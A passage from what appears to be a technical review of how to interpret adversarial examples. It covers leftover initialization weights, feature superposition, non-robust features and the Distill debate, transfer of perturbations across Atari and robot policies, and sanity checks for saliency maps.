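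Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a simple kind of neural network. It has d inputs and m hidden units, and decides by the sign of

N(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₘ max(0, wₘ·x),

where wᵢ·x is a weighted sum of the inputs. A hidden unit is active when its weighted sum is positive. The theorem makes these assumptions:

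- The training data lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused.
- Gradient descent trains only the weights wᵢ, which start at random values with variance 1/d. Each uᵢ stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m.
- There are many more unused dimensions than hidden units: ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d).

Then for any input x in the subspace, with high probability, some change z at right angles to the subspace flips the decision and satisfies

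‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/q) · √(d/ℓ),

where q is the number of active units that push against the current decision. The same direction works for every input, apart from its sign, and only the length depends on x.

The proof relies on the weights in the unused dimensions keeping their random initial values. The change z adds up those weights for the units that oppose the decision and subtracts them for the units that support it. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so each unit responds mainly to its own contribution to z. The active opposing units therefore become more active, while no supporting unit does. The proof needs many unused dimensions because with fewer, each unit would respond more to the other units' contributions.

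For images the size of CoinRun's, that requirement rules out any network with more than about 25 hidden units. The bound on the length of the change is loose. If half the dimensions are unused and a quarter of the units are active and opposed to the decision, the bound is 64 times the score. Melamed and colleagues call the change small because, for inputs near the boundary, the score grows much more slowly with d than the input's length does.

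Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover. They trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions and measured the distance to the boundary from 200 points. Starting with smaller first-layer weights moved the boundary further away in directions outside the data's subspace but hardly moved it within that subspace, as one would expect if weights left over from initialization were the cause.

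Another remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Fitting the data restores the useful weights, so only the unused ones fade. In the example above, if the unused weights shrank to 0.005 while the weight on x₁ stayed at 1, the smallest change that flips the decision would have length 0.89, and 80% of its squared length would lie in x₁.

A flip of this kind mostly reveals the random weights the network had before training. In the example, different initial weights would change the smallest flip without changing any decision on realistic inputs. The evidence for this is strong for small networks and for data that leave some dimensions unused. Melamed and colleagues leave curved data sets as an open problem.

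Leftover weights can't be the whole explanation, however. They should produce unrelated flips in networks with different random starting weights, but Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Examples made for a digit classifier with two layers of 200 units fooled a classifier with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time. Random noise about one and a half times as strong never fooled the smaller classifier, and noise more than four times as strong fooled it only 5% of the time. Some adversarial examples even transferred between networks trained on separate sets of images. Part of the pattern must therefore come from what the networks learn, which fits later evidence that models can learn to classify ordinary images from mislabelled adversarial ones.

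### Features that share space

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity, and when there are more features than dimensions, some of these directions have to overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others, an effect known as interference. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the strengths of the features and v₁, v₂ and so on are their directions, each of length 1, the reading of feature j is

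aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where vᵢ·vⱼ measures the overlap and is zero for directions at right angles.

Suppose a layer with only two numbers has to store three features, "ledge", "coin" and "buzzsaw". It can represent them as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −0.5. The reading for the ledge is then

ledge − 0.5 × coin − 0.5 × buzzsaw.

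Suppose the agent jumps when this reading is above 0.25, and each feature is 1 when its object is present and 0 when it is absent. A ledge on its own gives 1, and a ledge with one of the other objects gives 0.5, so the agent jumps in both cases. Without a ledge, the reading is never above 0, so the agent doesn't jump. The overlap changes the decision only if all three objects appear at once. If that never happens in the game, the decision to jump depends on the ledge alone.

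In a frame with only a ledge, the smallest change in feature strengths that flips the decision, measured by Euclidean distance, lowers the ledge from 1 to 0.5 and raises the coin and the buzzsaw from 0 to 0.25 each. The coin and the buzzsaw account for a third of the change's squared length, though neither affects jumping in any ordinary frame. This share rises with more crowding. For k features spread evenly over n dimensions it is 1 − n/k, so it would be 80% for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

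This error is harder to catch than the one with the staff code, because the network does represent coins and buzzsaws and may use them for other decisions. An investigator could confirm that both features are real and still be wrong to think that they affect jumping. The flip reveals which features share storage space with the one that does affect jumping.

Networks can afford this overlap because most features are absent from most inputs, which keeps the total interference small. An adversarial change can instead activate many overlapping features slightly, all pushing the same way. (Edits to a network's internal state can create unnatural combinations too.)

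In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested how far adversarial examples can be explained by superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has hidden units. Their toy models compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. Models store more features when those features are rarer in the training data, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features appeared. Across 30 models, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to small changes in the input. The main exception was when models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which temporarily made them less vulnerable.

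New models trained partly on adversarial examples stored fewer features per dimension. They were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number. These toy models only reconstruct their input and make no decisions, so the experiments measured increases in reconstruction error rather than flipped decisions.

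To study a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, a photograph classifier, trained to withstand adversarial changes of different sizes. Nobody can count a real network's features directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that approximate a layer's activity using a few features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features. In the last layer examined, a strong attack that adjusts the image in many steps raised the average from 126 to 351, but a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

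This is much weaker evidence than the toy models provide. Activity that varies in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, whether or not features overlap less. Shi and colleagues give another reason for caution about autoencoders: some whose feature directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they relied on indirect measures and could not change superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed.

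### Why robustness training might reduce overlap

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a model drop features that small changes can easily disrupt, leaving fewer to store. He tested this on the same kind of toy model, with 30 strong features multiplied by 6 and 70 weak ones multiplied by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels he tried, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The model with standard training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

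The match is perfect, but the set-up made it likely. The adversarial changes were a tenth as long as the average input, and the strong features account for nearly all of the input's length. I estimate from the published settings that these changes could be at least four times as large as a weak feature's maximum value, so an adversary could erase or fake any weak feature. Dropping a weak feature also adds little to the model's reconstruction error. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by removing fragile features, but it can't show that real networks lose robustness for this reason.

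Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from how evenly its activity is spread over an autoencoder's features. Adversarial training could increase this number while making the network more robust when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, but the number fell when the task was hard or capacity was limited. They found this pattern in several types of network, including ResNet-18, and concluded that it contradicts the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. Their measure depends on autoencoders, so it shares some of the weaknesses of the ResNet18 evidence, but the results suggest that counting features is not enough to predict how brittle a network will be.

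### Predicting a flip from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied actual decision flips in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in October 2025). In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. They could therefore recompute the right answer after every change and count a flip as adversarial only if the right answer had stayed the same.

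Their network compresses the evidence into fewer numbers than there are classes. They used its weights to calculate the change that would most efficiently raise one class's score over another's, and compared it with the changes that a standard attack found. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. These figures are less surprising than they look because the network is linear, so the calculated change is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and the attack also follows gradients.

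Removing the overlap is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learnt to keep the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial flips at any of the sizes tested. Adding classes while holding the number of dimensions fixed made the network steadily less robust. This is strong evidence that superposition can cause adversarial flips by itself. But in this task a network with enough dimensions can add up the evidence exactly, and no image classifier has an exact solution like this.

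The study also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the features were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of adversarial examples transferred. When the features tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, the networks learnt nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. An adversarial example that works on several networks may therefore reflect how features occur together in the training data, rather than what remains of each network's random starting weights.

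Stevinson and colleagues tested whether overlaps also shape flips in image classifiers by placing a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. When an adversarial change made one of these networks mistake a truck for a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps between classes in the final weights predicted these side effects well when ten classes shared two dimensions, with an average correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16.

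Part of that drop is expected, because in two dimensions a shift from "truck" towards "car" can take few other directions. But the low figure comes from attacks that succeeded, so something other than overlap between the classes must explain much of what those changes did. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

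They also found the effect without a narrow layer when they increased weight decay. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's final representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. In Melamed and colleagues' experiments, weight decay moved the boundary away by shrinking unused weights, but here it seems to crowd the features together. The same training setting can therefore weaken one cause of tiny flips and strengthen another, so a change in the size of the smallest flip after retraining does not by itself show which cause was responsible.

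## Non-robust features: when a tiny flip uses a pattern that predicts

Leftover weights and overlapping features both make tiny flips look like defects in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the training data are also responsible, because ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the right answer but that people do not notice. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using these patterns. If it uses one, a tiny change that reverses the pattern can flip the decision. A flip that looks like noise could therefore be evidence of what the network uses.

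### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E means the average over the data. A useful feature therefore tends to have the same sign as the label. It is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

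E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where the minimum is over all the changes δ that an adversary may make to x. A non-robust feature is useful, but this second average is below 0, so an adversary can make it point to the wrong answer.

Suppose half of a set of photographs show dogs (y = 1) and half show cats (y = −1). Ear shape gives f = 1 or f = −1 and matches the label in 90% of the photographs, so its usefulness, the average of yf, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A faint texture in the fur matches the label in 95% of them, so its usefulness is 0.9. If the permitted changes can move the ear feature by at most 0.1 and the texture feature by at most 2, the worst-case averages are 0.7 for the ears and −1.1 for the texture. The texture is therefore non-robust even though it is the better predictor, and training for accuracy would favour it. A different distance measure would permit different changes and could make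 the texture robust.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to teach a classifier with nothing else:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object.
2. For each training image they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "deer" for every cat.
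3. They changed the image slightly, within a set distance, so that the classifier assigned it to the target class. To a person, the cat still looked like a cat.
4. They labelled the changed image with the target class, so the new training set looked mislabelled.
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels alone.
6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

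Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The new classifier was right 63.3% of the time when the targets were random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. On larger photographs from a reduced version of the ImageNet collection, the figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%, in the same order. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

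The lower score, from the fixed rule, is the stronger evidence. Under that rule every picture of a cat carries the label "deer", so a classifier that learnt visible shapes would call ordinary cats deer and score close to zero. It can only do well by learning something that the tiny changes added and that ordinary pictures of deer also contain. With random targets, some of the accuracy might come from visible shapes, because a tiny change can add a faint trace of the target's shape. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. The fixed rule prevents this, because a faint trace cannot outweigh the picture's original shape, which teaches the classifier the wrong label for ordinary pictures.

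This is evidence that the first classifier uses the added pattern as well as being sensitive to it. The classifier responded to the pattern, which also occurs in ordinary inputs, unlike an entry in the bank's staff-code field. The pattern should therefore contribute to ordinary decisions.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the original experiment might be one case of learning from another model's errors. He trained a classifier on unmodified images that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on ordinary ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept the comparison but think it supports their own explanation. If a classifier associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will call a horse on grass a frog, and a new classifier trained on that error will learn to associate green with frogs too. The new classifier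 can learn something useful from such errors only if the first classifier's features were useful. It also learnt even when its architecture differed from the first one's, so it cannot simply have recovered the first one's weights.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing non-robust features from the data by rebuilding each training image to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. The new network withstood some adversarial changes, although its training had included none. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a network was 42.2% accurate under changes of up to 3/255 of the brightness range, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original images. At 8/255 its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Filtering the data moved the decision boundary only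 a little farther from ordinary images.

### Flips without a predictive pattern

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to this work. One of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), showed how to build adversarial examples that carry no useful features. Besides the classifier he attacked, Nakkiran trained ten others of the same design from different starting weights. At each step, he changed the image to push the attacked classifier towards the target class while keeping the other ten on the correct answer. A pattern that all the classifiers had learnt from the data would have moved the other ten as well, so this procedure tends to exclude it.

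With changes of up to 8/255, Nakkiran's examples fooled the attacked classifier 98.6% of the time. They transferred to a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for examples from a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the retraining experiment, using the next class in the list as the target. The classifier trained on his examples learnt to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels, so it got only 2.5% of ordinary images right and assigned 75.9% of them to the next class.

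Even the standard attack gave him a mixed result. The retrained classifier labelled 23.7% of ordinary images correctly, but it assigned 40.4% to the class after the correct one. When he limited the Euclidean length of the changes instead, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Engstrom and colleagues reply that their own retrained classifiers learnt the invisible patterns better than the visible shapes. The amount of predictive pattern in an adversarial example evidently depends on the attack.

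Nakkiran also built a task that, he argues, contains no non-robust features. A classifier has to tell all-black images from all-white ones, but the pixels are slightly noisy and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a simple weighted sum of them still classifies correctly when every pixel changes by 0.9. He trained a large network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then flipped the network's decision on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the vulnerability came from memorising wrong labels.

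His other objection is that the formal definition is empty, because every robust feature matches some non-robust feature on all the data. In the earlier example of a policy with 10,000 unused inputs, the one meaningful input, x₁, is robust if a permitted change can hardly move it. The policy's full score equals x₁ on every realistic input, so it is just as useful, but small changes to the unused inputs can reverse it. The score therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though the unused inputs predict nothing.

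Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures but argue that the retraining experiment rules them out. In a mixture, a tiny change would alter only the useless part. The useful part would then be paired with the wrong label, so the new classifier would fail on ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues also say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing every defect in a network would still leave it vulnerable. They see Nakkiran's result as support for a link between transfer and useful features, since his examples neither transferred to other networks nor taught a new classifier anything about ordinary images. They had already found that the original adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learnt most from the altered images.

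Gorton and Lewis give a partly different explanation, based on superposition. They suggest that retraining works because the attack activates combinations of useful features that interfere with each other. On either explanation, the experiment shows that tiny changes can carry information about real classes, but it cannot show that a particular flip does, since Nakkiran found flips that carry no such information for almost every image he tried.

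### Which kind is the smallest flip?

The attack in the original experiment pushed the image as far towards the target class as a set distance allowed, rather than looking for the smallest flip. A search for the smallest flip stops as soon as the decision changes, and there is some evidence that this makes the flip less likely to use a predictive pattern.

Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and measured how much the copies' average output changed with each successful flip. A score of 0 means the output did not change, and 1 means it changed as much as it would between two ordinary images from the two classes. They treat a score near 0 as a sign that the flip depends on a quirk of one network. The table gives the share of successful flips on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

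| Largest change allowed | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

In the standard network, most flips that needed a change of only one brightness level per colour value were specific to that network, while nearly all flips at eight levels (8/255) changed something that the copies also responded to. An investigator who always looks for the smallest flip is therefore more likely to find a quirk of one network.

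A low score might simply mean that the copies use the same pattern as the attacked network but the input lies slightly further from their boundaries, so a very small change hardly affects their output. But the size of the change cannot be the whole explanation. Crawford and colleagues also used a training method that favours weights that can be disturbed slightly with little harm. At 1/255, this method cut the share of low scores from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average change needed to alter the patterns that the copies shared was 0.013 of the brightness range (about three levels) with either method. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

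They also found a check that takes less computation and needs no copies. They applied the random mirroring, crops, small rotations and colour shifts that the network had seen in training to adversarial examples built by Nakkiran's method. The network went back to its original answer 85.7% of the time. Examples from a standard attack kept their new answer 95.1% of the time. A flip that disappears when the picture is changed slightly is poor evidence that the network uses the pattern in ordinary pictures.

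Even a pattern that passes these tests may be useful for only one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that kept only the non-robust features of a standard classifier. They compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn without labels, and scored each as a fraction of what the same method achieved on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, training on labels scored 0.645. A method that learns to match altered versions of the same picture scored 0.074, and one that learns to remove noise scored 0.141. When the images kept only robust features, all four methods scored between 0.672 and 0.880.

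Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts rather than real features. That may be too strong, because they extracted the features from a classifier trained on labels, which gives training on labels an advantage. Their conclusion also doesn't show that classifiers ignore these features, since a classifier can use a shortcut. But it is a reason not to assume that results from image classifiers carry over to game-playing agents, which learn from reward.

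Transfer between networks is also weaker evidence of non-robust features than the *Distill* exchange suggests. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples from adversarially trained networks transfer better than those from standard networks. Adversarial training is supposed to discourage non-robust features, so flips must be able to transfer for other reasons. For example, the networks may share features that withstand small changes but not the larger ones used in that test.

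### Reusing one state's flip in a game

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, used six Atari games to test whether a change that flips an agent's decision in one state also works in others. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of an environment such as a game.) Korkmaz picked a random state, computed the direction of a small change that flips the decision there, scaled it to a fixed Euclidean length, and added the same scaled change to every frame of another episode. The length was short enough that random noise of the same length hardly affected the agent's score. In a harder version, the direction came from a different game.

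Korkmaz measured the damage as

impact = (normal score − score with the change) / (normal score − worst possible score),

where the worst possible score comes from choosing the worst action in every state. The table gives the average impact over ten episodes for two ways of computing the flip. "Euclidean" looks for the smallest Euclidean change, and "mixed" adds a penalty on the sum of the changes, which alters fewer pixels.

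| Change added to each frame | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New direction for each frame, mixed | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| New direction for each frame, Euclidean | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| One direction from the same game, mixed | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| One direction from the same game, Euclidean | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
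| One direction from another game, mixed | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| One direction from another game, Euclidean | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Random noise | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

A reused direction did far more damage than noise in every game with the mixed measure, but with the Euclidean measure the result depended on the game. Directions from the same game did no more damage than noise in JamesBond and little more in BankHeist, and directions from another game did about as much damage as noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. The choice of distance measure can therefore affect whether a flip looks specific to one state or more general.

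Impact depends on which actions the flipped decisions lead to, as well as on how many decisions flip. In JamesBond, reusing one direction had a greater impact than computing a new one for every frame (0.61 against 0.10). The reused direction kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. The new directions pushed it towards a different action each time, and its score barely fell.

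Korkmaz therefore also counted which actions replaced the original ones. In CrazyClimber, 0.708 of the changes were to a single action. The share was 0.380 in BankHeist, 0.345 in JamesBond and 0.185 in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 0.279 of the changes were to the two actions that move the player directly left. RoadRunner has 18 actions, so an even spread would have put about 0.12 on those two.

Korkmaz treats a consistent shift towards one action as evidence that the direction corresponds to a non-robust feature the policy uses to choose that action. The absence of such a shift is not evidence against a feature, because the policy may use the same feature to choose different actions in different states. For instance, an enemy on the left might be a reason to jump in one state and to shoot in another.

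### What else could make a flip transfer

A single direction can flip the decision in every state, towards the same action each time, without matching anything in the game. Korkmaz's own analysis of a simple policy shows how. The policy scores each action a by a weighted sum w_a·s of the state s and picks the action with the highest score. Adding εw_b to s raises action b's score by ε‖w_b‖², and raises every other score by less as long as the weights for different actions are not too similar. A large enough ε therefore makes the policy choose b in every state where the gaps between scores are limited.

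Korkmaz uses this to explain why such directions exist, but the argument holds even if w_b doesn't reflect a feature of the game. In the example with 10,000 unused inputs, adding the nearest flip pushes towards the same action in every state, even though the flip mostly changes inputs that never vary. A consistent shift could therefore come from leftover weights. An attacker can also choose the action in advance. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes CopyCAT, which uses recorded observations to compute one fixed change for each target action. The attacker then applies the change for the chosen action to every frame.

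Experiments on Atari agents confirm that transfer across states is not enough. Tekgul and Asokan (2023), in *FLARE*, wanted a way to recognise stolen copies of a policy. They looked for fixed changes that altered one policy's actions in most states of Pong or MsPacman but had little effect on policies trained separately for the same game. They found such changes for all three training algorithms they tried. Under these changes, an exact copy almost always chose the same action as the original, while separately trained policies agreed with it less than half the time on average. A feature that any good player of Pong would use should have affected the other policies too. (Agreement is a strict measure, since a change could disrupt two policies in different ways.)

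They deliberately selected changes that did not transfer to other policies, so their result does not show how common such changes are. When they dropped that requirement in a further test, changes of up to 0.05 per pixel still mostly failed to transfer, while changes of 0.1 or more could. Similarly, in image classifiers, the smallest flips were the most likely to be specific to one network.

Flips that carry over to a different policy are better evidence of a pattern that predicts, because leftover weights are unlikely to explain them. Korkmaz applied directions from ordinary agents to agents trained to resist adversarial changes. Within the same game, the directions had an impact of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong, while the impact of noise never exceeded 0.06.

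Shared architecture might explain this transfer. A direction taken from CrazyClimber had an impact of 0.55 on the resistant RoadRunner agent, more than a direction from RoadRunner itself. Korkmaz infers that the games share non-robust features. But games that look so different may share little except the kind of network that plays them, and similar networks may be sensitive to similar patterns whatever they have learnt. Korkmaz compared architectures only in Pong, and only among four variants of one learning algorithm. Nearly every reused direction ruined the agent's score in Pong, so any difference between architectures was unlikely to show up there.

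*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that screen changes chosen without using any policy could degrade agents' performance about as much as computed adversarial directions. If many screen changes harm many agents, a direction computed for one policy can also harm another, even if the two have not learnt the same pattern. A comparison with random noise does not rule this out, because almost all random directions are harmless.

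In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked robot policies trained to copy human demonstrations, applying one fixed change to all camera images. The policies output continuous movements, so the researchers measured how often the robot completed its task. When the task was lifting a cube, a change computed for a simple policy reduced that policy's success rate from 97% to 7%. Separately trained copies succeeded 77% of the time under the same change, compared with 100% under random changes of the same maximum size. When the task was moving a can between bins, the copies' success rate fell to 2%, compared with 72% under random changes.

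The policies used the same type of image encoder in both tasks, so a shared architecture does not guarantee that a flip will transfer, and something about the task must matter too. In the can task, flips also transferred between learning algorithms. A change computed for a policy that builds its actions by removing noise step by step cut the simple policy's success rate to 1%. It also cut a transformer-based policy's success rate to 50%, compared with 93% under random changes. But all these policies shared the encoder design, and Kalra and colleagues leave open whether transfer comes from shared visual features, similar architectures, similar training objectives or similar behaviour.

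Retraining would be a more direct test. An investigator could record frames from a good agent's play, change each one slightly until the agent chose a different action set by a fixed rule, and label the frame with that action. The visible scene would then always predict the wrong move. A new network with a different architecture would learn from these frames alone and play the unaltered game. If it played better than a network trained on flips built by Nakkiran's method, the changes must have contained patterns that help choose actions in ordinary play. Neither Korkmaz nor Kalra and colleagues ran this test, so the evidence that flips use predictive patterns remains weaker for policies than for image classifiers.

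## Saliency maps and the tests they failed

A saliency map, unlike a flip, scores how much each part of the input mattered, usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. Researchers have put saliency maps through several hard tests, and many failed. Some of those failures also apply to flips, because the two methods are closely related.

### How maps relate to flips

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of an action's score, which is 1 for income and 4 for time in the job under the example bank's rule. The gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, whereas a flip must be large enough to change the decision. The smallest Euclidean flip is proportional to the gradient when the score is a weighted sum, but when the score is nonlinear, the gradient gives only the direction of the first step in a search for the flip.

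A perturbation map is made by changing the input itself. The method blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the policy's output changes, and repeats this across the screen. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version for Atari agents that treats pixels in groups of five and draws two maps, one for the choice of action and one for the agent's estimate of how well it will do. The method doesn't require the decision to change, so a patch can get the highest score in a frame even if blurring it or any other patch wouldn't flip the decision.

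Other methods compare the input with a baseline, such as a black picture or an average applicant, and divide the difference in score among the features. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's difference from the baseline. SHAP switches the features one at a time from baseline to actual values, in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect on the score. For the refused loan applicant, with the average successful applicant as the baseline, both methods give −3 to income and −20 to time in the job. These figures match those from the "principal reasons" approach in US credit law, so they can disagree with the smallest flip in the same way.

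### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A map that explains a network ought to change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the learnt weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, working back from the output towards the input and redrawing the maps at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large photograph classifier. Second, they trained networks on pictures of digits and clothes with shuffled labels, until each network had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should look different from those of a properly trained one.

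Plain gradients and GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps, although the positive and negative values had become scrambled. The method multiplies the gradient by the input's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is.

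Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The output closely resembled some of the maps, and the edges often fell on the parts of the picture that a person would expect to matter. The fact that a map looks sensible is therefore weak evidence that it describes the network.

Researchers still use these tests. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the first to a classifier of crop diseases, using 40 pictures of apple leaves. Randomising the final layer alone cut the rank correlation between the old and new GradCAM maps to 0.39. For SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, the correlation was still 0.81 when the last block of features was random too, and fell to 0.32 only when the randomisation went deeper.

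Whether a method passes can depend on how the test is set up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one of the original measures of similarity between maps because it can stay deceptively high after randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative.

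The smallest flip would usually pass the random-weights test, but sometimes for a bad reason. In the earlier example of a policy with 10,000 unused inputs, redrawing the leftover random weights would change nearly all of the flip but no realistic decision. The shuffled-label test would expose the problem, because a policy trained on real labels and one trained on shuffled labels would still have identical unused weights after training if they started from the same weights. Even if the weight on the one meaningful input were 1 in the first policy and 0 in the second, their gradients would have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

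A stricter test is whether a map finds the parts of the picture that affect the output. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, studied networks that detect AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews. They deleted the region that each map highlighted, measured how far the detector's score moved, and compared this with the effect of deleting a random region. For one detector, no map beat the random choice. That detector called 96 of 100 AI-edited photographs real, so it hardly reacted to the edits and left the maps little to explain. For a more responsive detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random choice on edited photographs and 8 did on wholly generated ones.

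Perturbation maps did best, but the test favoured them because it uses much the same operation that produces them. No version of GradCAM showed an advantage, although it had done well on randomisation tests. Kuturin and colleagues warn that outperforming a random map does not make an explanation faithful.

A flip already includes this check, because the search has to confirm that the decision changed. But deletion tests and flips share a weakness. A photograph with a hole in it and a frame with adversarial noise are both unlike anything in the detector's training data, so the policy's response to either may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary pictures.

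### Claims read off an Atari screen

Researchers tend to use saliency maps to explain how game-playing agents behave over many frames. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them cited saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims were explanations of what the agent was doing, and only three came with any further experiment. One of the claims was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would prove this wrong.

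They turned three such claims into predictions and tested them by moving objects within the game. The game then drew the new frame, so the agent always saw a picture that followed the game's own drawing rules. They tried gradient maps, perturbation maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

The first claim concerned Breakout, where a player can open a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learnt to aim there. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became brighter in some positions and dimmer in others. They also moved the ball and paddle to match, but this did not restore the pattern.

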